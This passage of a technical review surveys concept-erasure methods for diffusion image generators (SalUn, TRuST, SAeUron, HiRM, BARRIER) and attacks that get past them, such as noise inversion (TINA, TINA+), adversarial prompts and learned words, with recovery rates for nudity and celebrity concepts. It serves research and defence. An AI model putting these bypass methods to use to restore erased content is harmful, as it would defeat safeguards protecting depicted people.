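In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (CVPR 2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues hypothesize that a properly erased model should have no likely starting noise that produces a good picture of the concept. They therefore checked whether the noise was likely as well as whether the reconstruction was good. They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each, using an inversion method that refines every step and takes the picture's caption as its prompt.

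They measured likelihood under the standard normal distribution from which samplers normally draw the noise. For a noise vector with $k$ entries, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|z_T\|_2^2$$

so it depends only on the length of the vector. A vector of zeros is the most likely of all and generates a poor picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compare the scores with those of typical noise, and take the ratio

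$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\left(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\, \mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\right)}{\mathrm{EMD}\left(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\, \mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\right)}$$

$E$ is the set of noises recovered from pictures of the erased concept, $R$ is the set recovered from ordinary photographs, and $\mathcal{N}$ is fresh random noise. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. A value near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept are about as plausible as ordinary ones, while successful erasure should give a high value. The paper's made-up example of successful erasure scores 43.

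The preprint *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) gives the results for each model. Reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. A higher PSNR means the reconstruction is closer to the original picture, and the researchers count 25 or more as good. Each cell gives the range over the erased models, then the unerased model's score.

| Concept | PSNR | Detector finds the concept | Ratio $d$ |
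|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.05–34.32; 34.21 | 100%; 100% | 0.54–1.45; 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.33–32.50; 32.47 | 94–98%; 96% | 1.77–2.43; 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.41; 31.41 | 76–78%; 78% | 0.42–1.03; 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93–29.01; 28.97 | 80–86%; 82% | 1.05–1.98; 1.98 |
| Church | 28.71–28.76; 28.71 | 96%; 96% | 1.78–2.17; 2.06 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.27–27.61; 27.61 | 88%; 88% | 1.18–1.77; 1.76 |

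Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that none of the methods truly erased its concept, but the original model's scores make that harder to accept. On tench, every model, including the original, scores 31.41 dB. One would expect identical scores if inversion worked almost perfectly on all of the networks and the autoencoder, which none of these methods changes, limited the image quality. Either erasure left the ability to draw these pictures intact, or the test can't detect what erasure changed. Testing a model known to lack the concept would help decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

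The ratio can also be misleading. EraseDiff's 0.54 on nudity suggests general damage to the model more than a well-preserved concept, although it looks like the clearest failure in the table. The noises for nude pictures were about five times as far from typical noise as with the original model, and the noises for ordinary photographs were about 14 times as far, so the ratio fell because its denominator grew faster. Rusanovsky and colleagues do say that a value below 1 is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

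They also searched for several noises that lead to the same picture. Starting from unrelated photographs, they found at least ten for each of five pictures per concept. These noises pointed in very different directions, with average cosine distances between 0.61 and 0.81. The reconstructions were worse, and those of churches and Van Gogh's style fell below 25 dB. The researchers suggest that complete erasure may be intractable if so many noises lead to one picture. At the least, a developer can't realistically block them one at a time.

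To check whether inversion can reproduce anything, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model that had unlearned churches. The reconstruction reached only 15 dB, and its starting noise was less likely than that of the intact picture. This is some evidence that a model can reproduce a picture well only if the picture is plausible under that model. But the test used a single picture, and shuffled squares are implausible under any model, whether or not it has unlearned churches.

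### Prompts, learned words and inverted noise on the same models

Measuring how much easier inversion is than the other attacks requires testing them side by side. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this in *M-ErasureBench*, presented at WACV 2026, for three erasure methods, ESD, UCE and Receler. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 150 images per category with plain prompts. An object detector then checked each image for the erased category. They call the share of images in which it was detected the Concept Reproduction Rate, which is an ASR.

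The benchmark has three types of input (text prompts, learned words and inverted noise) and five settings. Text prompts are one setting. Learned words and inverted noise have two each, because an attacker can learn a word or invert a picture either on the erased model itself (white-box) or on the original model as a stand-in (black-box). Weng and colleagues add adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and a version of the black-box learned word in which the example pictures carry a little random noise.

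| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned word, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned word, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned word, black-box, noisy examples | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted noise, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted noise, white-box, concept named | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
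| Inverted noise, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted noise, black-box, concept named | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler's adversarial training makes Ring-A-Bell's prompts no more effective than plain ones, but little of that protection carries over to two other attacks. A word learned on the erased model recovers the concept 56.0% of the time, and inverted noise with an empty prompt recovers it 94.4% of the time, close to the original model's 96.1% on plain prompts.

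Most of these differences depend on whether the input uses the part of the model that erasure changed. Naming the concept during white-box inversion lowers the rate for ESD and Receler by about 35 points, because the name triggers the erasure. UCE's rate drops by less than four points, perhaps because UCE replaces the name with something harmless instead of pushing the image away from the concept. With an empty prompt, noise from the original model works as well on UCE as noise from the erased one. UCE's edit targets the embedding of the concept's name and probably leaves the predictions for an empty prompt almost unchanged. If so, the 95% result mostly reflects Stable Diffusion's behavior and is weak evidence about the edit.

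The attacker also does not need the exact model the developer started from. When Weng and colleagues computed the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it on erased versions of 1.4, the concept returned 89.9% of the time for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They say the mismatch makes the attack stronger than ordinary black-box inversion. That is true for ESD and Receler but not for UCE, where ordinary black-box inversion had restored the concept 95.2% of the time.

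### IRECE: interrupting the picture while it forms

Weng and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining, IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). At one chosen step during generation, it uses the cross-attention maps for the concept's name to find where in the latent the concept is taking shape. Every location above a threshold goes into a mask $M$, and IRECE replaces those parts of the latent with fresh noise $\xi$:

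$$z_t^{\text{new}} = (1 - M) \odot z_t + M \odot \xi$$

The erased model then finishes the picture by filling the gap with content that is now likely under the model. Intervening too early disrupts the overall structure, and intervening too late leaves visible seams and traces of the concept. The rates below are for inverted noise with an empty prompt, before and after the repair.

| Source of the noise | ESD | UCE | Receler |
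|---|---|---|---|
| Erased model | 92.9% → 35.1% | 94.9% → 54.5% | 94.4% → 42.2% |
| Original model | 57.3% → 29.0% | 95.2% → 54.7% | 79.0% → 37.9% |

These are large reductions, but every rate is still higher than the same model's rate on plain prompts. The reductions also vary widely by category. For ESD in the white-box setting, the rate fell from 90.7% to 9.3% for trucks but only from 98.0% to 62.7% for automobiles. Automobiles were already the hardest category to erase, and the part of the picture outside the mask, such as a road, may make the model more likely to draw another one.

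IRECE suits concepts that occupy a specific area of an image. A painter's style extends across the whole image, so a mask would either miss most of the style or cover most of the image. Weng and colleagues tested only objects. Like an output filter, IRECE is easy to leave out when running a downloaded copy of the model, so it fits best in a hosted editing service that inverts its users' photographs.

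### TINA: inversion with no text at all

The high rates for an empty prompt suggest dropping text, and Xiang and colleagues built TINA around this idea. Text normally helps inversion by keeping the predictions accurate, but in an erased model it makes them worse. On an ESD model that had unlearned tench, inversion guided by the word "tench" recovered the fish 30% of the time.

With an empty prompt, the small errors of standard inversion accumulate, and the result keeps the rough layout of the picture but loses its detail. TINA removes most of this error by going back to the exact relation between neighbouring latents. At each step, it adjusts $z_t$ until both sides agree:

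$$\min_{z_t}\;\left\|A_t\, z_{t-1} + B_t\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - z_t\right\|_2^2$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt. On the same tench model, a version with too little adjustment succeeded 46% of the time and the full version 70%. EasyInv, a recent general-purpose inversion method, managed 24% when it also had to work without text.

Xiang and colleagues generated their target images with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, using standard benchmark prompts. Their nudity test covers eight defences and six attacks, five of which work through text.

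| Defence | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.10% | 50.53% | 69.01% | 76.05% | 74.65% | 82.39% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 67.00% | 97.89% | 97.89% | 97.89% | 54.93% | 97.89% |
| UCE | 32.60% | 29.47% | 76.06% | 78.87% | 49.30% | 82.39% |
| MACE | 6.00% | 6.32% | 75.35% | 81.69% | 50.00% | 92.96% |
| RECE | 22.80% | 10.53% | 66.20% | 63.38% | 66.90% | 80.28% |
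| AdvUnlearn | 1.70% | 2.11% | 18.31% | 23.24% | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| SalUn | 1.70% | 0.00% | 15.49% | 13.38% | 2.82% | 71.13% |
| STEREO | 5.50% | 8.42% | 24.65% | 25.35% | 16.90% | 80.99% |

TINA has the highest or joint-highest success rate against every defence. Its lead is widest against SalUn and STEREO, the two defences that looked strongest. Text-based attacks get past SalUn at most 15.49% of the time and STEREO at most 25.35%, while TINA reaches 71.13% and 80.99%. Against AdvUnlearn, TINA's rate is only two percentage points higher than that of an attack using a learned word. The columns are not perfectly comparable, since MMA-Diffusion's rates come from 1,000 ready-made prompts, Ring-A-Bell's from 95 and the rest from 142 cases.

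The results for objects were similar. Against Scissorhands, another method that modifies selected weights, the text-based attacks recovered tench at most 6% of the time, while TINA recovered it 78% of the time. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from a generator that has a transformer in place of the U-Net, and TINA recovered them 70% of the time. They concluded that current methods only cut the link between words and pictures and leave the visual knowledge in place.

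### A network that knows nothing

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues published a follow-up, *TINA+*, that retracts part of this argument. They ran the inversion on a U-Net with random weights, which has learned nothing about any concept. TINA still recovered a recognisable Van Gogh from it for 60% of the target pictures and a recognisable Taylor Swift for 88%. The rates for standard DDIM inversion were 48% and 86%.

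A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network predicts zero noise whatever it receives. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $A_t$, and over the whole run the factors combine to

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z_0$$

The "starting noise" is a faint copy of the picture. Running the sampler forwards scales the copy back up, so the picture reappears even though the network contributes nothing. A real random network does not predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues still saw the latents shrink during inversion, when real noising would have made them grow.

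Their remedy is to monitor this growth. If one adds genuine noise to a latent $z_0$ with $D$ entries, its expected squared length at level $t$, which they call its energy, is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|_2^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

and its variance is

$$v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\left(m_t + \bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|_2^2\right)$$

TINA+ measures how many standard deviations the actual latent is from the expected value, and adds a penalty to the search when it falls too far below:

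$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|_2^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad L_{\text{energy}} = \max(0,\; -r_t - \tau)^2$$

The constraint has a wide tolerance $\tau$ and does not penalize latents that are too long, so it mainly prevents the collapse seen in the random network. The likelihood score of Rusanovsky and colleagues also depends only on length, but they check it once, at the end, while TINA+ checks length throughout.

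TINA+ also skips the first few inversion steps, where there is so little noise that the energy score is unreliable. It adds real noise to the picture and starts the inversion from there. On the random network, this change alone lowered the success rate to 28% for Van Gogh's style and 60% for Taylor Swift. Adding the energy penalty lowered both to zero.

### Which results survive

The fairest comparison is on Van Gogh's style, where Xiang and colleagues ran both versions and also have the random network as a control.

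| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32% | 70% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 72% | 70% |
| Ablating Concepts | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| MACE | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| SPM | 88% | 80% | 74% |
| RECE | 64% | 74% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 70% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 44% | 46% |
| Random weights | – | 60% | 0% |

The constraint removed all the false positives on the random network but hardly changed the results on the erased models, whose average fell from 69.5% to 66.8%. Most of TINA's earlier successes evidently did not rely on the trick that produced the false positives, because the constraint should then have removed them too.

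TINA+ succeeded on nudity 73.7% of the time against SalUn, 92.4% against AdvUnlearn, 97.5% against STEREO and at least 86% against the other five methods. Several of these rates are higher than TINA's, which is unexpected because TINA+ adds a constraint to the search. A change in the test set probably explains this, since the new percentages are consistent with 118 target pictures and the old ones with 142. The two sets of results therefore don't show whether the constraint helps or hurts.

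TINA+ also recovered erased concepts in the remaining tests. Averaged over eight defences, it recovered churches 89.5% of the time, parachutes 88.5%, garbage trucks 79.3% and tench 75.0%. After STEREO had erased three celebrities, five text-based attacks all scored zero, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. On the transformer-based generator, it recovered 42 of 50 parachutes.

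Xiang and colleagues report the random-network control only for Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift, so the results for nudity and objects depend on the assumption that the constraint works equally well for those concepts. That seems reasonable, since the energy formula doesn't depend on the concept. The results from *M-ErasureBench* are less secure, because its inversions had neither the constraint nor the control.

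### Does the model still hold the concept?

A random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A score of zero there shows only that constrained inversion needs a network that can denoise pictures, not that the network must know the particular concept. A model that is good at drawing stone walls, towers and skies might rebuild a church from noise that already encodes its layout, even if the model had never seen a church.

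A control model trained on everything except the concept would settle this. Pham and colleagues used one in their handwritten-digit test of learned words, but none of the inversion studies includes one. Without that control, a high reconstruction rate could mean either that the model kept the concept or that it kept only a general ability to generate images.

When TINA fails against STEREO on Van Gogh's style, the reconstruction keeps the target picture's composition but loses its brushwork and colours. One would expect this from a model that can still generate images but has partly lost the style. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. These failures indicate that the test can detect a loss, which makes TINA's higher success rates against the other seven methods more convincing.

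In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of a picture hidden in the noise by adding a fixed direction to the erased model's internal activations while it generates new scenes. To find this direction, they compare the activations of the original and erased models, pick out features whose response to the concept has weakened, and derive the direction from the original model's values. The same direction is used for every scene and every starting noise, so it can't contain a particular picture. After UCE had erased cats, adding the direction brought them back in 76% of images, compared with none for random directions of matched size. For nudity, the rates were 59% and 5%. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters came back rarely or not at all. These figures are somewhat flattering, because each is the better result from two versions of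 the test. Shi and colleagues also warn that the direction carries information from the original model, and that the erased model may be using this information to build the cat.

Together, these results make it more likely than not that most erasure methods leave much of the concept in place. The partial-image and learned-word tests had already suggested this while giving the model less information about the target image, so inversion adds less evidence than its very high recovery rates imply.

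### Does the attack help anyone misuse the model?

Running TINA requires the erased model's weights and a picture of the concept, and it produces a slightly worse copy of that picture, so the user gains no new image. Rusanovsky and colleagues say they are not proposing an attack, and the many starting noises they find for each picture all regenerate that same picture. Xiang and colleagues call their method an attack, but they score it on regenerated target images, not new ones.

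Inversion might matter in practice only for editing, where a service may invert a user's photograph and regenerate it with a different prompt. In the white-box tests by Weng and colleagues, the erased object was still present 71% to 77% of the time when the prompt was just "image", and 48% to 57% of the time when it was "object". A company that relies on erasure to keep a concept out of its editing tool should therefore expect the concept to survive in uploaded pictures that already contain it. These experiments don't test whether such a tool would also add the concept to a picture that lacked it, which is the more serious question for misuse.

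So SalUn's 71.13% does not mean that a misuser would get new explicit images seven times out of ten. A developer who promises only that a model won't produce new images of a concept has a good case for excluding TINA from the threat types that count. That case no longer holds if the developer claims to have removed the concept from the weights. The developer would then need to show that inversion works no better on the erased model than on one that never learned the concept.

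## Methods that edit only the parts of the network tied to the concept

Many erased models still hold the concept, possibly because developers change the wrong weights. Several researchers therefore try to find the part of the network that holds a concept and edit only that part, hoping to remove more of the concept with less harm to other images. This can work only if the concept is confined to a limited part of the network and they find that part.

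### SalUn: one mask, chosen before training

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, choose the weights before erasure begins. They measure how strongly each weight affects the ordinary training loss on a set $D_f$ of images of the concept, and select those above a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\,|\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*; D_f)| \ge \gamma\,\right), \qquad \theta = \theta^* + m \odot \Delta\theta$$

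The mask $m$ is one for each selected weight and zero for the rest, so training can change only the selected weights. One loss term trains the model to make its prediction for the concept's name match its prediction for some other prompt. A second term, the ordinary loss on other images, protects the model's other abilities.

The threshold is usually the median gradient, so the mask selects half of the weights and the edit is not very localized. The choice of weights still seems to matter, though the evidence is only a handful of sample images. When Fan and colleagues used a random mask on a small model trained to forget airplanes, some requests for an airplane produced pure noise, and images of other classes got worse.

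For nudity, Fan and colleagues tested only the I2P prompts, without any optimised attack. Other groups later tested UnlearnDiffAtk against SalUn and got very different results. Lee, Kim and Hwang measured an ASR of 9.80% in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), while Mansi and colleagues measured 32.0%. Both rates are well below the 71.13% that TINA reached.

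### TRuST: a new mask after every update

Mansi and colleagues see two faults in SalUn's mask. Fan and colleagues compute it only once, although the weights that matter most change during training, and they base it on errors in predicted noise, which are a weak measure of whether a picture shows the concept. TRuST (Targeted Robust Selective fine-Tuning), which Mansi and colleagues presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, changes both how often the mask is computed and what it is based on.

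Each training step starts with a search. The developer generates an image $I_c$ from a prompt $c$ for the concept and computes the CLIP score between the two. The gradient of that score shows which weights in the query, key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers affect the match most:

$$G = \left|\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CLIPScore}(I_c, c)\right|, \qquad M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_i > \mu_G + \xi\,\sigma_G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

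Here $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, and $\xi$ is normally 2. Mansi and colleagues call whatever passes the threshold "concept neurons". The developer then takes one training step on one of two losses. The first is the Concept Influence Penalty (CIP), which penalises the number of concept neurons:

$$L_{\text{CIP}} = \beta \sum_i M_i + L_{\text{prev}}$$

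The second, Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR), makes the predicted noise for the concept less sensitive to the weights:

$$L_{\text{CSR}} = \beta \log\left|\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}\right| + L_{\text{prev}}$$

CSR uses the logarithm because the raw gradients are tiny. Both losses include the same preservation term, which is the ordinary training loss on a set of harmless concepts $c_p$:

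$$L_{\text{prev}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, t) - \epsilon\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The update changes only the selected weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, M \odot \nabla_\theta L$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The developer then computes a new mask for the next step.

Unlike ESD's loss, CIP and CSR don't specify what the model should draw instead. CIP also relies on a count, which changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The paper doesn't explain what the code uses in its place.

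Without the preservation term, erasing "dog" with CIP also damaged images of cats, but not of mountains or rocks. The protection seems to extend beyond the listed concepts. When Mansi and colleagues preserved 40 everyday concepts and held out another 40, the two groups had almost the same CLIP scores after erasure (30.53 and 30.68).

At $\xi = 2$, the search found 15 concept neurons, and erasure took 110 steps. At $\xi = 3$, it found seven, and erasure took 300 steps. A threshold of two standard deviations would normally select thousands of individual weights in matrices this large, so the "neurons" counted here are probably larger units, such as attention heads.

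### TRuST's results

Mansi and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared TRuST with 13 other methods, three of which are in the table. SAeUron blocks selected features while the model runs. The last two columns give two measures of utility, the rise in FID over the original model and the CLIP score.

| Model | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Rise in FID | CLIP score |
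|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 7.6% | 37.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 0.09 | 29.4 |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 32.0% | 27.31 | 26.2 |
| SAeUron | 2.4% | 45.7% | 41.7% | – | 19.7% | 0.33 | 30.89 |
| TRuST (CSR) | 0.13% | 0.93% | 7.7% | 0.46% | 1.75% | 0.030 | 30.43 |
| TRuST (CIP) | 0.11% | 0.83% | 6.2% | 0.27% | 1.18% | 0.016 | 30.95 |

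TRuST had the lowest attack success rate under all five sets of prompts, and its images were almost as good as the original model's. The comparison leaves out STEREO, one of the strongest earlier defences. The paper also overstates TRuST's lead on P4D. It reports a lead of 14.33 points over the strongest baseline, but that is the lead over MACE. SalUn scored 1.3%, so TRuST's lead over the strongest baseline is about one point.

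The loss of quality was small only on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With CIP, FID rose by 4.79 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 3.10 on SDXL-Turbo, a faster generator, although the attack rates stayed low (1.2% and 1.53% for Ring-A-Bell). Erasing Van Gogh's style with TRuST lowered the score for its presence from 0.883 to 0.183, but it also lowered the score for the other content in the prompts from 0.933 to 0.817. The drop was largest for flowers and trees, presumably because Van Gogh painted so many of them.

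TRuST can also erase a combination, such as a child drinking alcohol, while keeping children and alcohol as separate concepts. CSR suits this better than CIP, which tends to suppress weights that the combination shares with its parts. Erasing four such combinations with CSR raised FID by only 0.75. Mansi and colleagues did not attack these models, so nobody knows how well the combinations stay erased under attack. When they erased ten harmful concepts at once, the share of requests on which erasure worked fell to 90.6%.

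It is unclear whether TRuST's low attack rates come from its new mask or its losses. To test the mask, Mansi and colleagues modified SalUn to recompute its own noise-based mask after every step. This reduced the steps SalUn needed from 1,300 to 900, while TRuST needed 100 with CIP and 60 with CSR. But TRuST also uses different losses from SalUn, and the paper reports no attacks on the modified SalUn.

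### Lower precision and 30 steps of fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a model can store its weights at lower precision, and the rounding might undo a delicate edit. Mansi and colleagues compared 32-bit weights with two 16-bit formats. With CIP, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.9% of the time with 32-bit weights and 3.9% and 4.4% of the time with the 16-bit formats. For CSR, the three rates were between 4.9% and 5.3%. Rounding to 16 bits made no clear difference, but the test did not include the much coarser 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

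The full-precision ASR of 4.9% is surprising because it is about four times the 1.18% in the main results, which should come from the same kind of model under the same attack. The rate on I2P prompts is also higher, at 0.83% instead of 0.11%. A separate training run or a different set of prompts could account for these differences, but the paper does not explain them. Even 4.9% would be a very good result, but the discrepancy suggests treating TRuST's ASR under this attack as a few percent.

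In the other test, Mansi and colleagues trained the erased model on 349 captioned nude images for 30 steps. The ASR on I2P prompts rose from 0.27% to 0.38%. They did not retrain any other erased model this way, so the result could mean either that TRuST resists retraining or that 30 steps are too few to restore much in any model. They also measured recovery only with ordinary I2P prompts, and optimised prompts might have produced a higher ASR.

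### Van Gogh switches off, "dog" does not

Mansi and colleagues also tried the simplest edit, setting the activations of the concept neurons (the values they pass on as the network processes an input) to zero without any training. If those neurons alone held the concept, this should have removed it.

The search found 23 neurons for Van Gogh. Switching them off removed the style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, including one of a realistic man, so the neurons evidently had other uses. The search found 14 neurons for "dog", but the model still drew dogs with all of them off. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the information about dogs is spread across the whole network, and give this as their reason for recomputing the mask.

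The test covers two concepts, and the evidence is sample images. The 14 neurons might also be the wrong ones, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a weight, which may be a poor guide to the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Still, the result fits the idea that a painter's style depends on a fairly narrow route through the cross-attention layers, while many layers contribute to a dog's shape and parts.

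### SAeUron: editing features while the model runs

A neuron that serves several concepts is a poor unit to edit. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for better units. This is a small network that describes each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

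TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on the output of a single cross-attention block. To find the features that belong to a concept, they score each feature $i$ by how much more of the total activation it accounts for when the prompt contains the concept:

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

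Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation, $D_c$ is data with the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ is data without it. During generation, SAeUron multiplies the top-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active. It needs only about two features per object on average.

Cywiński and Deja tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and everyday objects. A classifier failed to recognise the erased concept in 96.76% of images for styles but only 84.23% for objects. The gap was smaller for ESD (98.58% and 92.15%) and UCE (98.40% and 94.31%), which do not first locate the concept in the network. This modestly supports the view that objects are harder to locate than styles.

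The only attack in the SAeUron paper is UnlearnDiffAtk on the same benchmark, where SAeUron lost little accuracy. SAeUron did much worse in the nudity tests by Mansi and colleagues, where Ring-A-Bell succeeded 45.7% of the time. Cywiński and Deja warn that SAeUron is less accurate on content its autoencoder was not trained on, which may have contributed to the worse result.

SAeUron leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a downloaded copy can run the model without it. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) put the edit into the weights by training one cross-attention block to reproduce outputs that an autoencoder has corrected. They chose the block by looking for the concept's strongest features, which for nudity they found in one of four blocks, though they illustrate this with a single input. By contrast, *SAEmnesia* (2025), another autoencoder method,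 describes concept representations in large diffusion models as distributed and entangled.

### HiRM: editing the first layer of the text encoder

A concept's name may be easier to locate than its appearance. Lee and colleagues cite causal-tracing experiments, in which researchers disturb a prompt's representation and then check which layer's original output restores the picture. In the text encoder, these experiments pointed to the first layer block for attributes such as styles and objects.

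Editing that block directly causes a lot of damage. Lee and colleagues tried pushing its output for nudity in random directions, and the share of nude images fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 18.7. The early layers hold general building blocks that many concepts share, and the encoder assembles them into a specific meaning only later. HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection) therefore trains the first block but measures the loss at the last one:

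$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t - a\, r_t\right\|_2^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's final output for token $t$ out of $T$, $r_t$ is the target and $a$ sets its strength. One version uses random targets, and the other, HiRM-S, uses meaningful ones, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". For nudity, HiRM-S gets the target by subtracting an estimate of the concept from the output for a nudity prompt.

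HiRM-S scored 96.20% on UnlearnCanvas for erasing styles and the same for objects. After it erased nudity, Ring-A-Bell succeeded at most 1.05% of the time, MMA-Diffusion 3.30% and UnlearnDiffAtk 19.01%, while the CLIP score fell only from 31.5 to 30.6. The version with random targets did almost as well, which suggests that Ring-A-Bell's low success rate is not due to HiRM-S using Ring-A-Bell's own method to estimate nudity.

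Lee and colleagues also ran two of the image probes, on ten objects and three styles. When the original model ran the first five denoising steps, the concept came back in 9.4% of images, compared with 42.7% for UCE. With extra noise, it came back in 7.0%, compared with 21.9% for UCE. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%, higher than for UCE or any of the other six models in the comparison.

HiRM gets these low rates without changing the U-Net, so the part of the model that draws churches can still draw them. The altered text embedding must be steering the half-formed picture away from a church. A low rate on the completion test can therefore come from avoidance as well as removal, at least when the head start is short and the prompt is still in use. Anyone who replaces the edited text encoder with the public one gets the original model back.

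Because HiRM changes only the text encoder, developers can combine it with methods that change the rest of the model. On FLUX.1, using the shortest of three prompt lengths, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 41.05% of the time against ESD, 37.89% against HiRM and 12.63% against the two together. HiRM is weak here partly because FLUX.1 has a second text encoder, which HiRM does not edit.

### BARRIER: a bound on what changes elsewhere

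In BARRIER, Miksa and colleagues limit how much an edit affects activations outside the concept's region. They record a layer's activations for the concept and find the few directions in which these vary most. The concept's region is the box that contains the middle 90% of values along each of these directions, and the regions to protect lie on either side of it.

If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its bias by $\Delta b$, the output for an activation $x$ changes by

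$$\left(\Delta W \mu + \Delta b\right) + \Delta W_f\, z_f + \Delta W_r\, z_r$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the concept, $z_f$ is the position of $x$ along the concept's directions, $z_r$ is its position along all others, and $\Delta W_f$ and $\Delta W_r$ are the matching parts of $\Delta W$. BARRIER penalises the first and last terms everywhere, but the middle term only in the protected regions. There, it uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of values at once, to find the smallest and largest change that any activation in the region could undergo. The sum of their squares is an upper limit on the squared size of the middle term for every activation in the region. UCE, by contrast, protects only the particular embeddings on the developer's list.

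This guarantee covers what the model keeps, and Miksa and colleagues state that it does not ensure the concept is gone. The evidence for erasure therefore comes from the attack tests, in which BARRIER resisted learned words much better than UCE did (13.68% against 70.52%) but was weaker against UnlearnDiffAtk. BARRIER uses the erasure loss from SalUn, which also did well against learned words, so the loss may explain BARRIER's resistance to them as much as the choice of region does.

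The guarantee does not prevent visible changes either. It applies to one layer at a time, and it holds outside the protected regions but weakens with distance from them. On FLUX.1, BARRIER cut nudity detections on I2P from 605 to 171 and barely changed the CLIP score, but it raised FID from 21.32 to 31.11.

### Has localisation closed the gap?

The table gives each method's highest ASR for nudity under any prompt attack discussed here, followed by its ASR under the two attacks that broke most earlier defences. A dash means that no paper discussed here reports a result.

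| Method | What it edits | Worst prompt attack | Learned word | Starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Half of the weights, chosen once | 32.0% | 2.8% | 71.1% |
| TRuST (CIP) | Cross-attention weights, chosen anew at each step | 6.2% | – | – |
| SAeUron | Features of one block, during generation | 45.7% | – | – |
| HiRM-S | First block of the text encoder | 19.0% | – | – |
| BARRIER | Selected layers, within limits | 37.9% | 13.7% | – |

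TRuST has nearly closed the gap for prompt attacks, if other groups can reproduce its results. Its robustness to other attacks is an open question because its main tests use only prompts, and a low ASR under prompt attacks does not reliably predict a low ASR under other attacks. For example, Miksa and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against MACE only 5.26% of the time, while learned words succeeded 66.31% of the time.

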